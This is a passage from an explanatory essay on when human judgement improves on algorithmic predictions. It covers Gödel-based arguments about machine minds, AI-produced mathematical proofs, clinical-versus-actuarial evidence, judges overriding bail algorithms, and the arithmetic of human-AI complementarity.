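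The size of the harms matters too. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a reoffender does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If that ratio is *c* and the scores are calibrated, the policy that minimizes expected harm is to treat people as high-risk when their probability of reoffending is above 1/(1 + *c*). The threshold is 28% for a ratio of 2.6 and about 6% for a ratio of 15. A program can calculate the threshold instantly once it has the ratio. A language model could suggest a ratio, but a defendant might reasonably question its right to decide.

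People can also question what the figures measure. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the risk in such tools as that of a future arrest. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, the groups' base rates will differ even if they behave the same way. The equation would still hold, but it would be about arrests rather than behaviour, much as the healthcare algorithm was about spending when the hospital cared about need.

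### What a machine can't prove about itself

Some philosophers have looked to logic for a task that will always need a person. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel studied formal systems, which derive theorems from fixed axioms by fixed rules. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent system that can do basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, usually called G, that amounts to "this sentence can't be proved in this system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, which means G is true.

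The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded from this that minds aren't machines. His argument has four steps:

1. A machine follows definite rules, so whatever it can prove about numbers corresponds to the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a sentence G that the machine can't prove.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
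4. So whatever machine anyone offers as a complete model of the mind, a person can do something that it can't.

An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine would have a new G. Lucas argued that even a machine with a rule for adding such sentences forever would have one that it couldn't prove. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994, and also claimed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in the brain.

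The trouble is in the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, G is true, which the machine can also prove. To outdo the machine, a person has to know that the system is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, there is wide agreement that the argument fails here, because it is very unlikely that people can always tell whether a system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam first raised this objection in 1960. Even experts can misjudge their own systems. In 1932 Alonzo Church, one of the founders of computer science, suggested to Gödel that a system Church had devised might escape the theorem, but two other logicians later proved that system inconsistent.

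If the system is meant to model the person's own mind, she would need to know that she is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if she is such a system, she can't prove hers. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas a truly inconsistent reasoner would be willing to assert anything. He added that people have to assume their own consistency to think at all.

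But someone can need an assumption without knowing that it is true, and mistakes can last for years. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* gives the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which had a flaw that nobody found for 11 years. Penrose replied that such errors can be corrected, and that his argument needs only the truths that mathematicians find "unassailable". His critics asked how to recognise such truths.

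Another critic, C. H. Whiteley, applied the argument to Lucas himself with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, although other people can see that it is true. If so, Lucas has a limitation much like the machine's. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded more modestly from Gödel's theorem that a person may be a machine but be unable to find out which one.

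*Provability of Consistency* (2026) challenges the idea that machines have this blind spot. It argues that standard arithmetic can verify its own consistency in David Hilbert's sense, by showing, for each actual derivation, that it contains no contradiction. This is weaker than proving the single sentence Gödel used to express consistency, and people may disagree about whether it is enough. Putnam's objection to Lucas doesn't depend on whether it is.

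A narrower version of Lucas's idea is correct. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) considers an AI that predicts whether programs will finish running and may decline to answer. The AI is accurate if its answers are never wrong, and trusted if its users assume it is accurate. In the simplest version, someone writes a program that queries the AI about whether that same program will finish. If the AI answers yes, the program runs forever. Otherwise, it stops at once. Either answer would be wrong, so an accurate AI has to decline, and the program then stops.

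Anyone who trusts the AI can work through these steps and conclude that the program will finish, which the AI can never correctly say. Panigrahy and Sharan infer that no AI can at once be accurate, be trusted and solve every problem that people can provably solve. Here a person contributes by reasoning about the machine from outside. But a second AI that assumed the first was accurate could reach the same conclusion, so the advantage doesn't depend on being human. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't trying to separate human reasoning from AI in general.

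### Who has the ideas in mathematics

Mathematical results released in 2026 are evidence against a looser belief, held by many people who have never heard of Gödel's theorem, that machines can calculate but only people have mathematical insight. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results produced by AI. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a large family of optimisation problems, getting even slightly better answers than the standard approximations is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks each logical step.

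The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She told him that the AI had invented a new code, unlike the ones researchers had been using, and called it "alien craziness". Coming up with a construction that specialists hadn't thought of is a large part of what people mean by insight. Another result answered a question about quantum computing that Aaronson had helped pose in 2007. Most experts had expected the opposite answer.

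People were making progress on these problems too. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), three computer scientists who had heard rumours of the AI proof rushed to publish their own milestone result. The AI results continued in November, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean version is 17.4 million lines long. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture that researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. Aaronson (2026) points out in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs give slightly different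 bounds.

None of this refutes Lucas's formal argument. He accepted that machines might do nearly everything better than people, and claimed only that each machine has one sentence it can't prove. He also defined machines in a way that protected his conclusion, writing that a device complex enough to have a mind of its own would no longer count as a machine. But the new proofs make his argument matter much less. A research team deciding whether it needs a mathematician won't care much that its AI can't prove one specially constructed sentence, particularly when the mathematician also relies on unproved consistency. Anyone who accepts a proof because Lean has checked it, for example, is assuming that Lean's rules are consistent.

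Lean can verify a proof that no one understands. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model what one central component was supposed to do, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper. Aaronson expects mathematicians to spend years on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because they won't be satisfied until they can explain and reconstruct its ideas for themselves.

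People also chose most of the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, although Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that only people could choose them. Moshkovitz can imagine a good future for mathematicians who have creative ideas and use AI to help check and carry them out. She still thinks there may be a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that uses a more natural code. The first proof already shows that the conjecture is true, but she might want a second to see why.

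## What human judgement adds to a calculation

Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Few decisions outside mathematics have a checker like that, so organisations often ask a person to catch the machine's mistakes. The usual argument for doing so has four premises:

1. People have information that the model lacks.
2. That information bears on the outcome.
3. People can tell when to use it.
4. The gain from using it is greater than the harm from the errors they introduce.

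If all four are true, a person working with a model will make better decisions than the model alone. But a radiologist might know something important about one patient that the classifier doesn't, and still make the results worse overall by overruling it on twenty others because of mistaken hunches.

### Broken legs

Paul Meehl, the psychologist who compared clinicians with formulas in 1954, gave the best-known example of a person having information that a model lacks. A table of past behaviour shows that a certain Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that will put the probability near zero, but the table has no column for broken legs because they are too rare. In a broken-leg case, a person knows a decisive fact that the model does not use. The radiologist has such a case if a patient mentions that another hospital took a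 biopsy from the same spot last month and found nothing.

Meehl accepted that clinicians can spot such things, but he doubted that anyone should take their word for it. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) quotes his reply to a clinician who insists that a particular patient is different. Meehl said that someone should count how often the clinician is right when he makes this claim, and ignore him if the actuarial table still does better, so "always the actuary will have the final word".

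Cases like the broken leg, where a person knows a relevant fact that the formula lacks, are also becoming rarer. In Meehl's day, a clinician had to turn an interview into numbers before a formula could use it, but Recht points out that language models can now process detailed electronic health records. If the other hospital's biopsy report is in the patient's file, a program can find it, perhaps more reliably than a tired radiologist can. People still have a clear advantage only when they know something that nobody has recorded.

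### A test for extra information

Comparing an expert's accuracy with a formula's can't show whether the expert has useful information that the formula lacks. A doctor might notice an important sign that the formula leaves out and still do worse, because she weighs everything else less consistently. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for whether experts have such information, separate from whether they are more accurate than the formula.

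They applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts about each patient, such as blood pressure and pulse. With hindsight, a patient needed admission if he had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. The test works like this:

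1. Find two patients with the same nine facts, so that no program using only those facts could tell them apart.
2. Toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the doctors' decisions for the two patients, but leave what happened to the patients unchanged.
3. Do this for every pair, then count the mistakes in the shuffled set of decisions.
4. Repeat the shuffle 1,000 times and see how often the shuffled decisions are as good as the real ones.

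If the doctors relied only on the nine facts and chance, their real decisions should be about as accurate as the shuffled ones. If shuffling nearly always adds mistakes, the doctors' decisions must also reflect other information about the outcome.

Most swaps would have made no difference, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. Among 1,000 identical pairs, 42 swaps would have added mistakes and 2 would have removed them. By luck alone, those 44 pairs should split about evenly, and the chance of a split this favourable to the doctors is less than one in ten billion.

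So the doctors did have relevant information that the score lacked. One candidate is whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and aren't part of the score. Yet simple rules based on the score were right more often than the doctors:

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients needing admission who got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% |
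| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The most accurate rule would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who needed a bed, which no hospital would want. The cut-off of 1 is a fairer comparison, and it was still more accurate than the doctors while missing very few extra patients. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might therefore replace its doctors with the score and lose their knowledge.

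The result applies only to those nine facts. If the hospital recorded blood thinner use and added it to the score, some or all of the doctors' advantage might disappear. The test also works only if a decision doesn't affect the outcome it is supposed to predict. In these hospitals a different specialist usually decided on urgent treatment, which reduces this problem, but admission may still have made treatment more likely.

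That assumption fails for college advisers, whose job is to change what happens to students. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to them by checking whether their actions are linked to students' later results after accounting for the college's data. A link could mean that advisers knew which students to help, or that the help worked for whoever received it, so a positive result is only a first step towards showing expertise.

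### When to trust a hunch

Doctors with useful information still have to know which of their hunches to act on. Kahneman and Klein (2009), two psychologists who had spent their careers on opposite sides of this question, tried to work out where they disagreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition worked. Fire commanders rarely compared options. They thought of one plausible plan, ran through it in their heads, and changed it only if they saw a problem. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers went through particular incidents with them and found a range of signs the nurses had been relying on. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were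 the opposite of the signs in adults. Other researchers then used the findings to train new nurses.

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he could tell how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. He still felt certain when he assessed the next candidate, and he called this feeling the illusion of validity.

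Kahneman and Klein agreed that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough for the available signs to be reliably connected to what happens next, and the person needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance, as in poker, where luck plays a large part but better play wins more over time. The two conditions are linked because experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*. Kahneman and Klein also conclude that how sure people feel is not a reliable sign of how accurate they are.

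This casts doubt on the idea that people can tell when to use what they know. The radiologist can't tell from her own feelings whether to trust her judgement, so she or her hospital has to look at how she learned. She gets quick feedback only on the patients she calls back, not those she sends home, so her sense that a suspicious scan is harmless may be poorly trained.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that a person and a model can both be well calibrated and still be less accurate together than either is alone, if their joint decisions sometimes follow one and sometimes the other based only on their stated probabilities. Someone who is right in 95% of the cases where she feels 95% sure may be right much less often in the subset where the model disagrees with her. The exception is justified certainty, which is always safe to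 follow. Knowing about a broken leg comes close to that, but a bad feeling about a scan doesn't.

One-off decisions can't meet the conditions for skilled intuition, because nobody can practise them. With ambiguous questions, people can't check their answers. If a school hasn't decided what makes its best teacher the best, the head teacher can't learn from later results whether she picked the right one. People are especially likely to appeal to experience in such cases, even though predictions based on it have the least support there.

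It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that a formula must be better.

  

Formulas have no record on unprecedented cases either. Recht notes that if new cases are completely unlike the old ones, neither the clinician nor the actuary has a basis for predicting them. In 1952 the epidemiologist Bradford Hill made a related point to doctors who rejected statistics because every patient is unique. If that were strictly true, he said, their experience with earlier patients would be no guide either.

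Most new situations have familiar parts. A fire commander may never have seen a particular warehouse before, but he has seen many roofs about to collapse. In an unfamiliar case, a person may be able to recognise which parts her experience covers and notice that the model is being used outside the conditions it was built for. She can also say what she wants from the decision, which doesn't require a record of successful predictions.

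### What people gain and lose by overruling

If a model is right on 90% of cases, someone who overrules its yes-or-no answers at random will spoil nine correct answers for every wrong one she fixes. To improve on the model's accuracy, she has to be very good at finding its mistakes.

The longest-running evidence compares people with formulas directly. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. By Recht's summary, the formula was clearly better in 46% of the comparisons, the two were close in 48%, and people were clearly better in about 6%. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions, 52% favoured the formula and 10% the clinician. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic)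 Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) attributes the few cases where people did better partly to chance and partly to clinicians having more data than the formula.

Recht argues that the contest is rigged. Suppose that 70 of every 100 patients with identical records have a disease, and that a forecaster gives all of them the same probability *p*. A common way to score her is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the disease as 1 and its absence as 0. Her average penalty is

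0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*² = (*p* − 0.7)² + 0.21

which is lowest when *p* is 0.7, the rate in the group. Nobody who sees only the records can improve on that rate, and counting past cases is an obvious way to estimate it. Once everyone agrees to use the same data and to judge by averages, a statistical rule has nearly won before the contest starts.

Recht's algebra is right, but the evidence still has value. Clinicians could have come close to the best possible forecast, but the studies show that they often fell short. A patient who wants the correct diagnosis also has good reason to prefer the method that is right more often. Recht's objection is stronger when people care about something the score leaves out, as a judge might when a defendant is the only person looking after a child. His algebra also doesn't cover a person with extra facts, because knowing who has a broken leg splits the group.

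Most of these comparisons set a person against a formula, but the argument for human involvement is about a person who sees the formula's answer and changes it when necessary. Companies routinely forecast sales this way, with a program predicting demand for each product and a planner adjusting the figure. In 2009 Robert Fildes and colleagues published a study of more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were also much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones, which suggests wishful thinking.

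A planner who makes a large change probably has a specific reason, such as a promotion that isn't in the program's data. Small changes look more like tinkering. If so, a company could keep most of the benefit by asking planners to change a forecast only when they can name a reason.

Human judgement does less well in bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used New York City records to train an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk, then simulated letting it decide whom to release. Crime, measured mainly by failure to appear in court, could have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population could have fallen by up to 41.9% with no more crime. These are estimates, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms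 help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan later analysed 758,027 New York bail decisions and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who, unlike those in that simulation, were working with an algorithm. The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A points-based risk score produced a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and the judges could overrule it for any reason. They overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

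A lenient judge will see more released defendants miss court or get arrested again, even if she is good at predicting who will. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, which let the researchers estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

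On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% would have done no worse by overruling it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The better and weaker judges had similar experience and politics, and they overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar in the data. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

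These results support keeping some judges involved, but a court would struggle to act on them because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably which ones belonged to the successful 10%. Public pressure doesn't seem to improve judges' decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same researchers found that judges facing re-election more often followed recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

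The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. Much of their extra information was therefore already on paper, including details of the charges and notes about mental illness. The risk score couldn't use those notes, but a current language model can read them, so the better judges may not have the same advantage over a system built in 2026.

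Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analysed seven clinical case studies in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They found what they call a dominance trap, in which a much more accurate algorithm can discourage people from correcting its remaining mistakes, even though they still have the information to do so.

### Letting a formula combine the judgements

The psychologist Robyn Dawes suggested having people choose the factors that matter, decide whether each one makes the outcome more or less likely, and score each case on those factors. A formula would then add up the scores.

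The sociologist Ernest Burgess had done something like this for parole in Illinois in 1928. He chose 21 factors, such as whether a man had held a job, scored each as 0 or 1, and added them up. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime. Of the 25 with fewer than five points, 19 did. Burgess also compared his method with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. The first was correct for 85% of the men expected to succeed on parole and 30% of those expected to fail. The second was correct for 80% and 51%, and Burgess's method, with a cut-off of ten points, for 86% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas his method gave a prediction for every man.

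Adding up scores works well partly because people are inconsistent. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from 11 personality-test scores. For each clinician, he built a formula that imitated that person's judgements. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. It used the clinician's usual way of weighing the scores but applied it the same way every time.

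Angelova and colleagues built a similar imitation of their judges, using only the information available to the risk algorithm. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, so their extra information only added noise. The better judges did better than their imitation, which suggests these judges were using relevant facts the imitation lacked.

Dawes found in 1979 that the formula's exact weights often matter little, as long as each factor counts in the right direction. In one of his examples, people forecast students' grades from ten facts about each student. The average correlation between their forecasts and the real grades was 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. Adding up the ten facts with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60.

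Kahneman had tried a version of this in the Israeli army in the 1950s. He told interviewers to score recruits on six separate traits and leave the overall prediction to a formula. When they complained that he was turning them into robots, he let them close their eyes at the end and give an overall score as well. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had. To his surprise, so did the score they gave with their eyes closed. The interviewers' intuition became useful once they had gathered the facts and scored each trait separately.

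Dawes's method still depends on people agreeing on which outcome to predict. If a hospital wants to predict need but chooses factors that predict cost, it will consistently predict cost instead. A short list of factors also can't include every rare event. The radiologist could score the shape and spread of the specks and let a formula combine her scores with the classifier's 70%, but she would still need a way to report last month's biopsy.

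## When a combination can be more accurate than its parts

The radiologist and her classifier can be more accurate together than either is alone only if they misread different scans and whoever makes the final decision can tell often enough which of them is right. If they misread the same scans, choosing between their answers can't correct any mistakes.

### Different mistakes

Suppose the radiologist and a program each estimate the width of a lump, and the hospital averages the two figures. Assume that neither estimate is consistently too high or too low, and that their errors are typically the same size. The benefit of averaging then depends on the correlation between the errors, *ρ*, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated:

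squared error of the average = squared error of one estimate × (1 + *ρ*)/2

Averaging does not reduce the squared error when *ρ* is 1, and halves it when *ρ* is 0. A negative correlation reduces the error further, because one estimate tends to be too high when the other is too low.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured such correlations for people and image classifiers. They distorted 1,200 photographs at four strengths, and 145 people each sorted 200 of the resulting images into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven", and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five classifiers sorted the same images, and a statistical model combined the answers in pairs. After allowing for the right answer, the correlation between leanings towards each category was about 0.7 for two people, between 0.65 and 0.75 for two classifiers,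 and only about 0.4 for a person and a classifier. By the formula above, averaging would leave 85% of the squared error at a correlation of 0.7, but 70% at 0.4.

A person paired with a classifier could do better than two people, even when the classifier was less accurate than a person. A hospital might therefore gain more from adding a less accurate classifier than from adding a second radiologist. But mixed pairs beat both pairs of people and pairs of classifiers only when the person and the classifier were about equally accurate.

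Taking confidence into account also improved accuracy. On the most distorted images, the mixed pairs were right 64% of the time when the model used only the category each party had chosen. Adding the person's confidence rating raised this to 69%. Using both parties' confidence, and correcting for the mistakes each tended to make, raised it to 75%. The model made all these final decisions, after being trained on images with known answers to determine how much weight to give each party.

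Language models learn largely from what people have written, so their mistakes may be closer to people's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with GPT-5's and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.22 for the results of 43 survey experiments and 0.96 for questions from a forecasting benchmark. The second figure doesn't by itself show that people and the model reasoned alike. If an event happens, every forecast below 100% was too low, and if it doesn't, every forecast above 0% was too high, so two forecasters' errors will tend to move together even if they reasoned separately. The human forecasts in that sample also had a larger squared error than answering 50% to every question would have produced.

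Byun and Wilder wanted to know when a person can be sure of gaining from an AI whose accuracy she doesn't know. If she knew exactly how its forecasts related to the outcomes, almost any new information in them would help her. If she knows only that they have some connection with the truth, she can still guarantee a gain as long as the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. With a positive correlation, she needs

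*γ* < *δ* × *v*

Here *γ* is the largest covariance the two errors might have (correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1), *δ* is the smallest covariance the AI's forecasts might have with the truth, and *v* is the share of the variation in the human forecaster's forecasts that is error. A good forecaster has a small *v*, so even a little shared error can rule out a guarantee. Byun and Wilder tried prompts that might make the AI's errors less like people's, but only one of 12 attempts produced a negative correlation. In that case, the cautious combination had about 6% less squared error than the best use of the human forecasts alone.

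An AI's advice can even make a person less accurate if she doesn't notice that it relies on information she already has. Suppose a doctor averages four equally reliable clues, and the AI's advice is based on one of them. If she averages in the advice as a fifth clue, she counts one clue twice, and her expected squared error rises by 12%. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study this mistake, which psychologists and economists call correlation neglect.

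One of their examples shows how much can depend on whether the two judgements are independent. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. After two independent flags, it is 83.1%. But if the AI responds to the same features of the X-ray as the doctor and always flags the same patients, its flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who wrongly thinks the flags are independent might start treatment believing the chance of disease is 83% when it is 6.5%.

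In this model, the effect of a better AI depends on how much of its information the person already has. If the overlap is small, even a weak AI helps. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes the person less accurate, a better one produces synergy, and a very good one is more accurate alone than with her. If the overlap is large, the assisted person is never the best choice, however good the AI is. These results assume that she never learns to allow for the overlap. If she did, there would be more room for synergy.

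### Who is right when they disagree

Correlations show how much two parties could gain from each other, but their actual gain depends on how they settle their disagreements. Campagner and colleagues derive the exact conditions for a gain. They code each case with three digits for whether the person's first answer, the machine's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). In a 101 case, the machine was wrong and the person rightly overruled it, as she would after spotting a broken leg. In a 010 case, the machine was right but she overruled it.

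To compare the team with the machine, they can ignore every case in which both were right or both were wrong. The same goes for comparing the team with the person. Using each code for the number of such cases,

team's right answers − machine's right answers = (101 + 001) − (010 + 110)

team's right answers − person's right answers = (011 + 001) − (100 + 110)

Synergy means that both differences are above zero. If the final decision always matches the answer of the person and the machine when they agree, there are no 001 or 110 cases. Synergy then occurs exactly when 101 cases outnumber 010 cases and 011 cases outnumber 100 cases. That is, when the two disagree, the person must be right in more than half of the cases where the final decision matches her answer, and the machine must be right in more than half of the cases where it matches the machine's.

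People do sometimes reject a shared answer, perhaps because the machine's reply made them look again. Where there are more than two options, the team may also choose one that neither party proposed, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out. Rearranging the two differences gives a condition that covers these cases as well:

101 − 010 > 110 − 001

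011 − 100 > 110 − 001

The right-hand side is the net harm from rejecting shared answers. Each kind of correction has to outweigh it.

Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven medical studies. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision.

| Study | 101 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 110 | 001 | Person | Machine | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
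| Knee MRI | 202 | 238 | 46 | 21 | 11 | 1 | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 71 | 102 | 71 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Spine X-rays | 45 | 9 | 38 | 5 | 16 | 10 | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 410 | 649 | 376 | 75 | 53 | 4 | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 336 | 350 | 184 | 61 | 10 | 3 | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 494 | 345 | 174 | 141 | 15 | 52 | 83% | 80% | 84% |
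| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 954 | 251 | 827 | 540 | 173 | 245 | 77% | 73% | 80% |

In the knee study, the team got 15 more of the 1,548 decisions right than the radiologists alone and 46 fewer than the machine. Each three-digit code counts the decisions in which the radiologist, the machine and the team, in that order, were right (1) or wrong (0). The team beats the machine if 101 minus 010 is greater than 110 minus 001. This first condition fails, because the differences are −36 and 10. The team beats the radiologists if 011 minus 100 is greater than 110 minus 001. This second condition holds, because the differences are 25 and 10.

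The colorectal study meets both conditions easily. When only the endoscopists were right, the team sided with them (101) in 703 more cases than it did when only the machine was right (010). It sided with the machine when only the machine was right (011) in 287 more cases than when only the endoscopists were (100). The team rejected a wrong shared answer in 245 cases and a correct one in 173. Out of 10,580 cases, it got 359 more right than the endoscopists alone and 775 more than the machine. The spine study shows why the general condition is useful. Clinicians there rejected more correct shared answers than wrong ones, for a net loss of six cases, but the two kinds of correction gained 36 and 33, which more than made up for it.

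The three studies with synergy are the ones in which the person was more accurate than the machine. In the other four, Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians rejected too much correct advice, although the paper attributes the lack of synergy to the dominance trap set by a strong algorithm. The final decision in those four studies followed the clinician in 68% to 87% of disagreements, and clinicians wrongly rejected the machine's advice at least five times as often as they wrongly accepted it. The knee radiologists weren't giving in to the machine, since they kept their answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they were right and the machine was wrong. They were less accurate than the machine because they also kept their answer in 238 of the 284 cases where they were wrong and the machine was right.

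This is partly arithmetic, because when two parties disagree and one of them is right, it is more often the more accurate one. Someone who nearly always keeps her own answer will therefore do well when paired with a weaker machine and badly when paired with a stronger one, even if she has no idea when her answer is the right one. To gain from a stronger machine, she has to be selective about when she keeps her own answer.

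In the knee study, the radiologists, the machine or both were right in 95% of cases, so someone who always knew whom to believe would have been right 95% of the time. For the colorectal study, the figure is 87%. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes comparing teams with this ideal chooser instead of with whichever party is better on average. Even the colorectal team fails to beat the ideal chooser, as must any team that only chooses between the two answers. Averaging numerical estimates can beat it, because the average can be better than either estimate, as when a lump is 10 mm wide and the two estimates are 8 and 12 mm.

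Ferrario suggests that the stricter standard may suit high-stakes decisions. But a hospital deciding whether to use a pairing still needs the ordinary standard, because an ideal chooser isn't one of its options. The stricter standard is more useful for measuring how far the pairing's accuracy falls short of an ideal chooser's.

### Different strengths for different groups

Being selective is easier if each party is clearly better at some kinds of case. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) illustrates this with a doctor and an algorithm that grade a disease from 0 to 5. On average, the doctor is off by 0.75 of a grade and the algorithm by 0.5. Two types of patient are equally common, and the doctor gives her own view 25% of the weight for type 1 and 75% for type 2. The table shows average errors when the two parties' strengths differ a little and when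 they differ a lot.

| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Small contrast:* type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| *Large contrast:* type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctor relies on the right party in both examples, but synergy occurs only in the one with the large contrast. If she gave her own judgement 90% of the weight for type 1 and 10% for type 2 in the first example, she would be relying mostly on the wrong party, and the average error would be 0.79, worse than either party alone.

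The combination can be more accurate than either the doctor or the algorithm even when both do worse on the same type of patient. In another of the examples, the doctor's errors are 1.48 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47. With the same weights as before, the combination's average error is again 0.45. The gain comes from how much the doctor's errors differ from the algorithm's, and they can still differ when one group is harder for both, as blurred scans might be.

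Donahue and colleagues also prove that synergy is impossible if either the doctor or the algorithm is at least as accurate as the other for every type of patient, or if the doctor gives herself the same weight for every type. The second result doesn't apply to the lump example, where a plain average helped, because they assume that the team's error for each type of patient lies between the doctor's and the algorithm's. That is reasonable when the team follows one or the other, but an average of two estimates can be more accurate than both for the same patients because the errors partly cancel.

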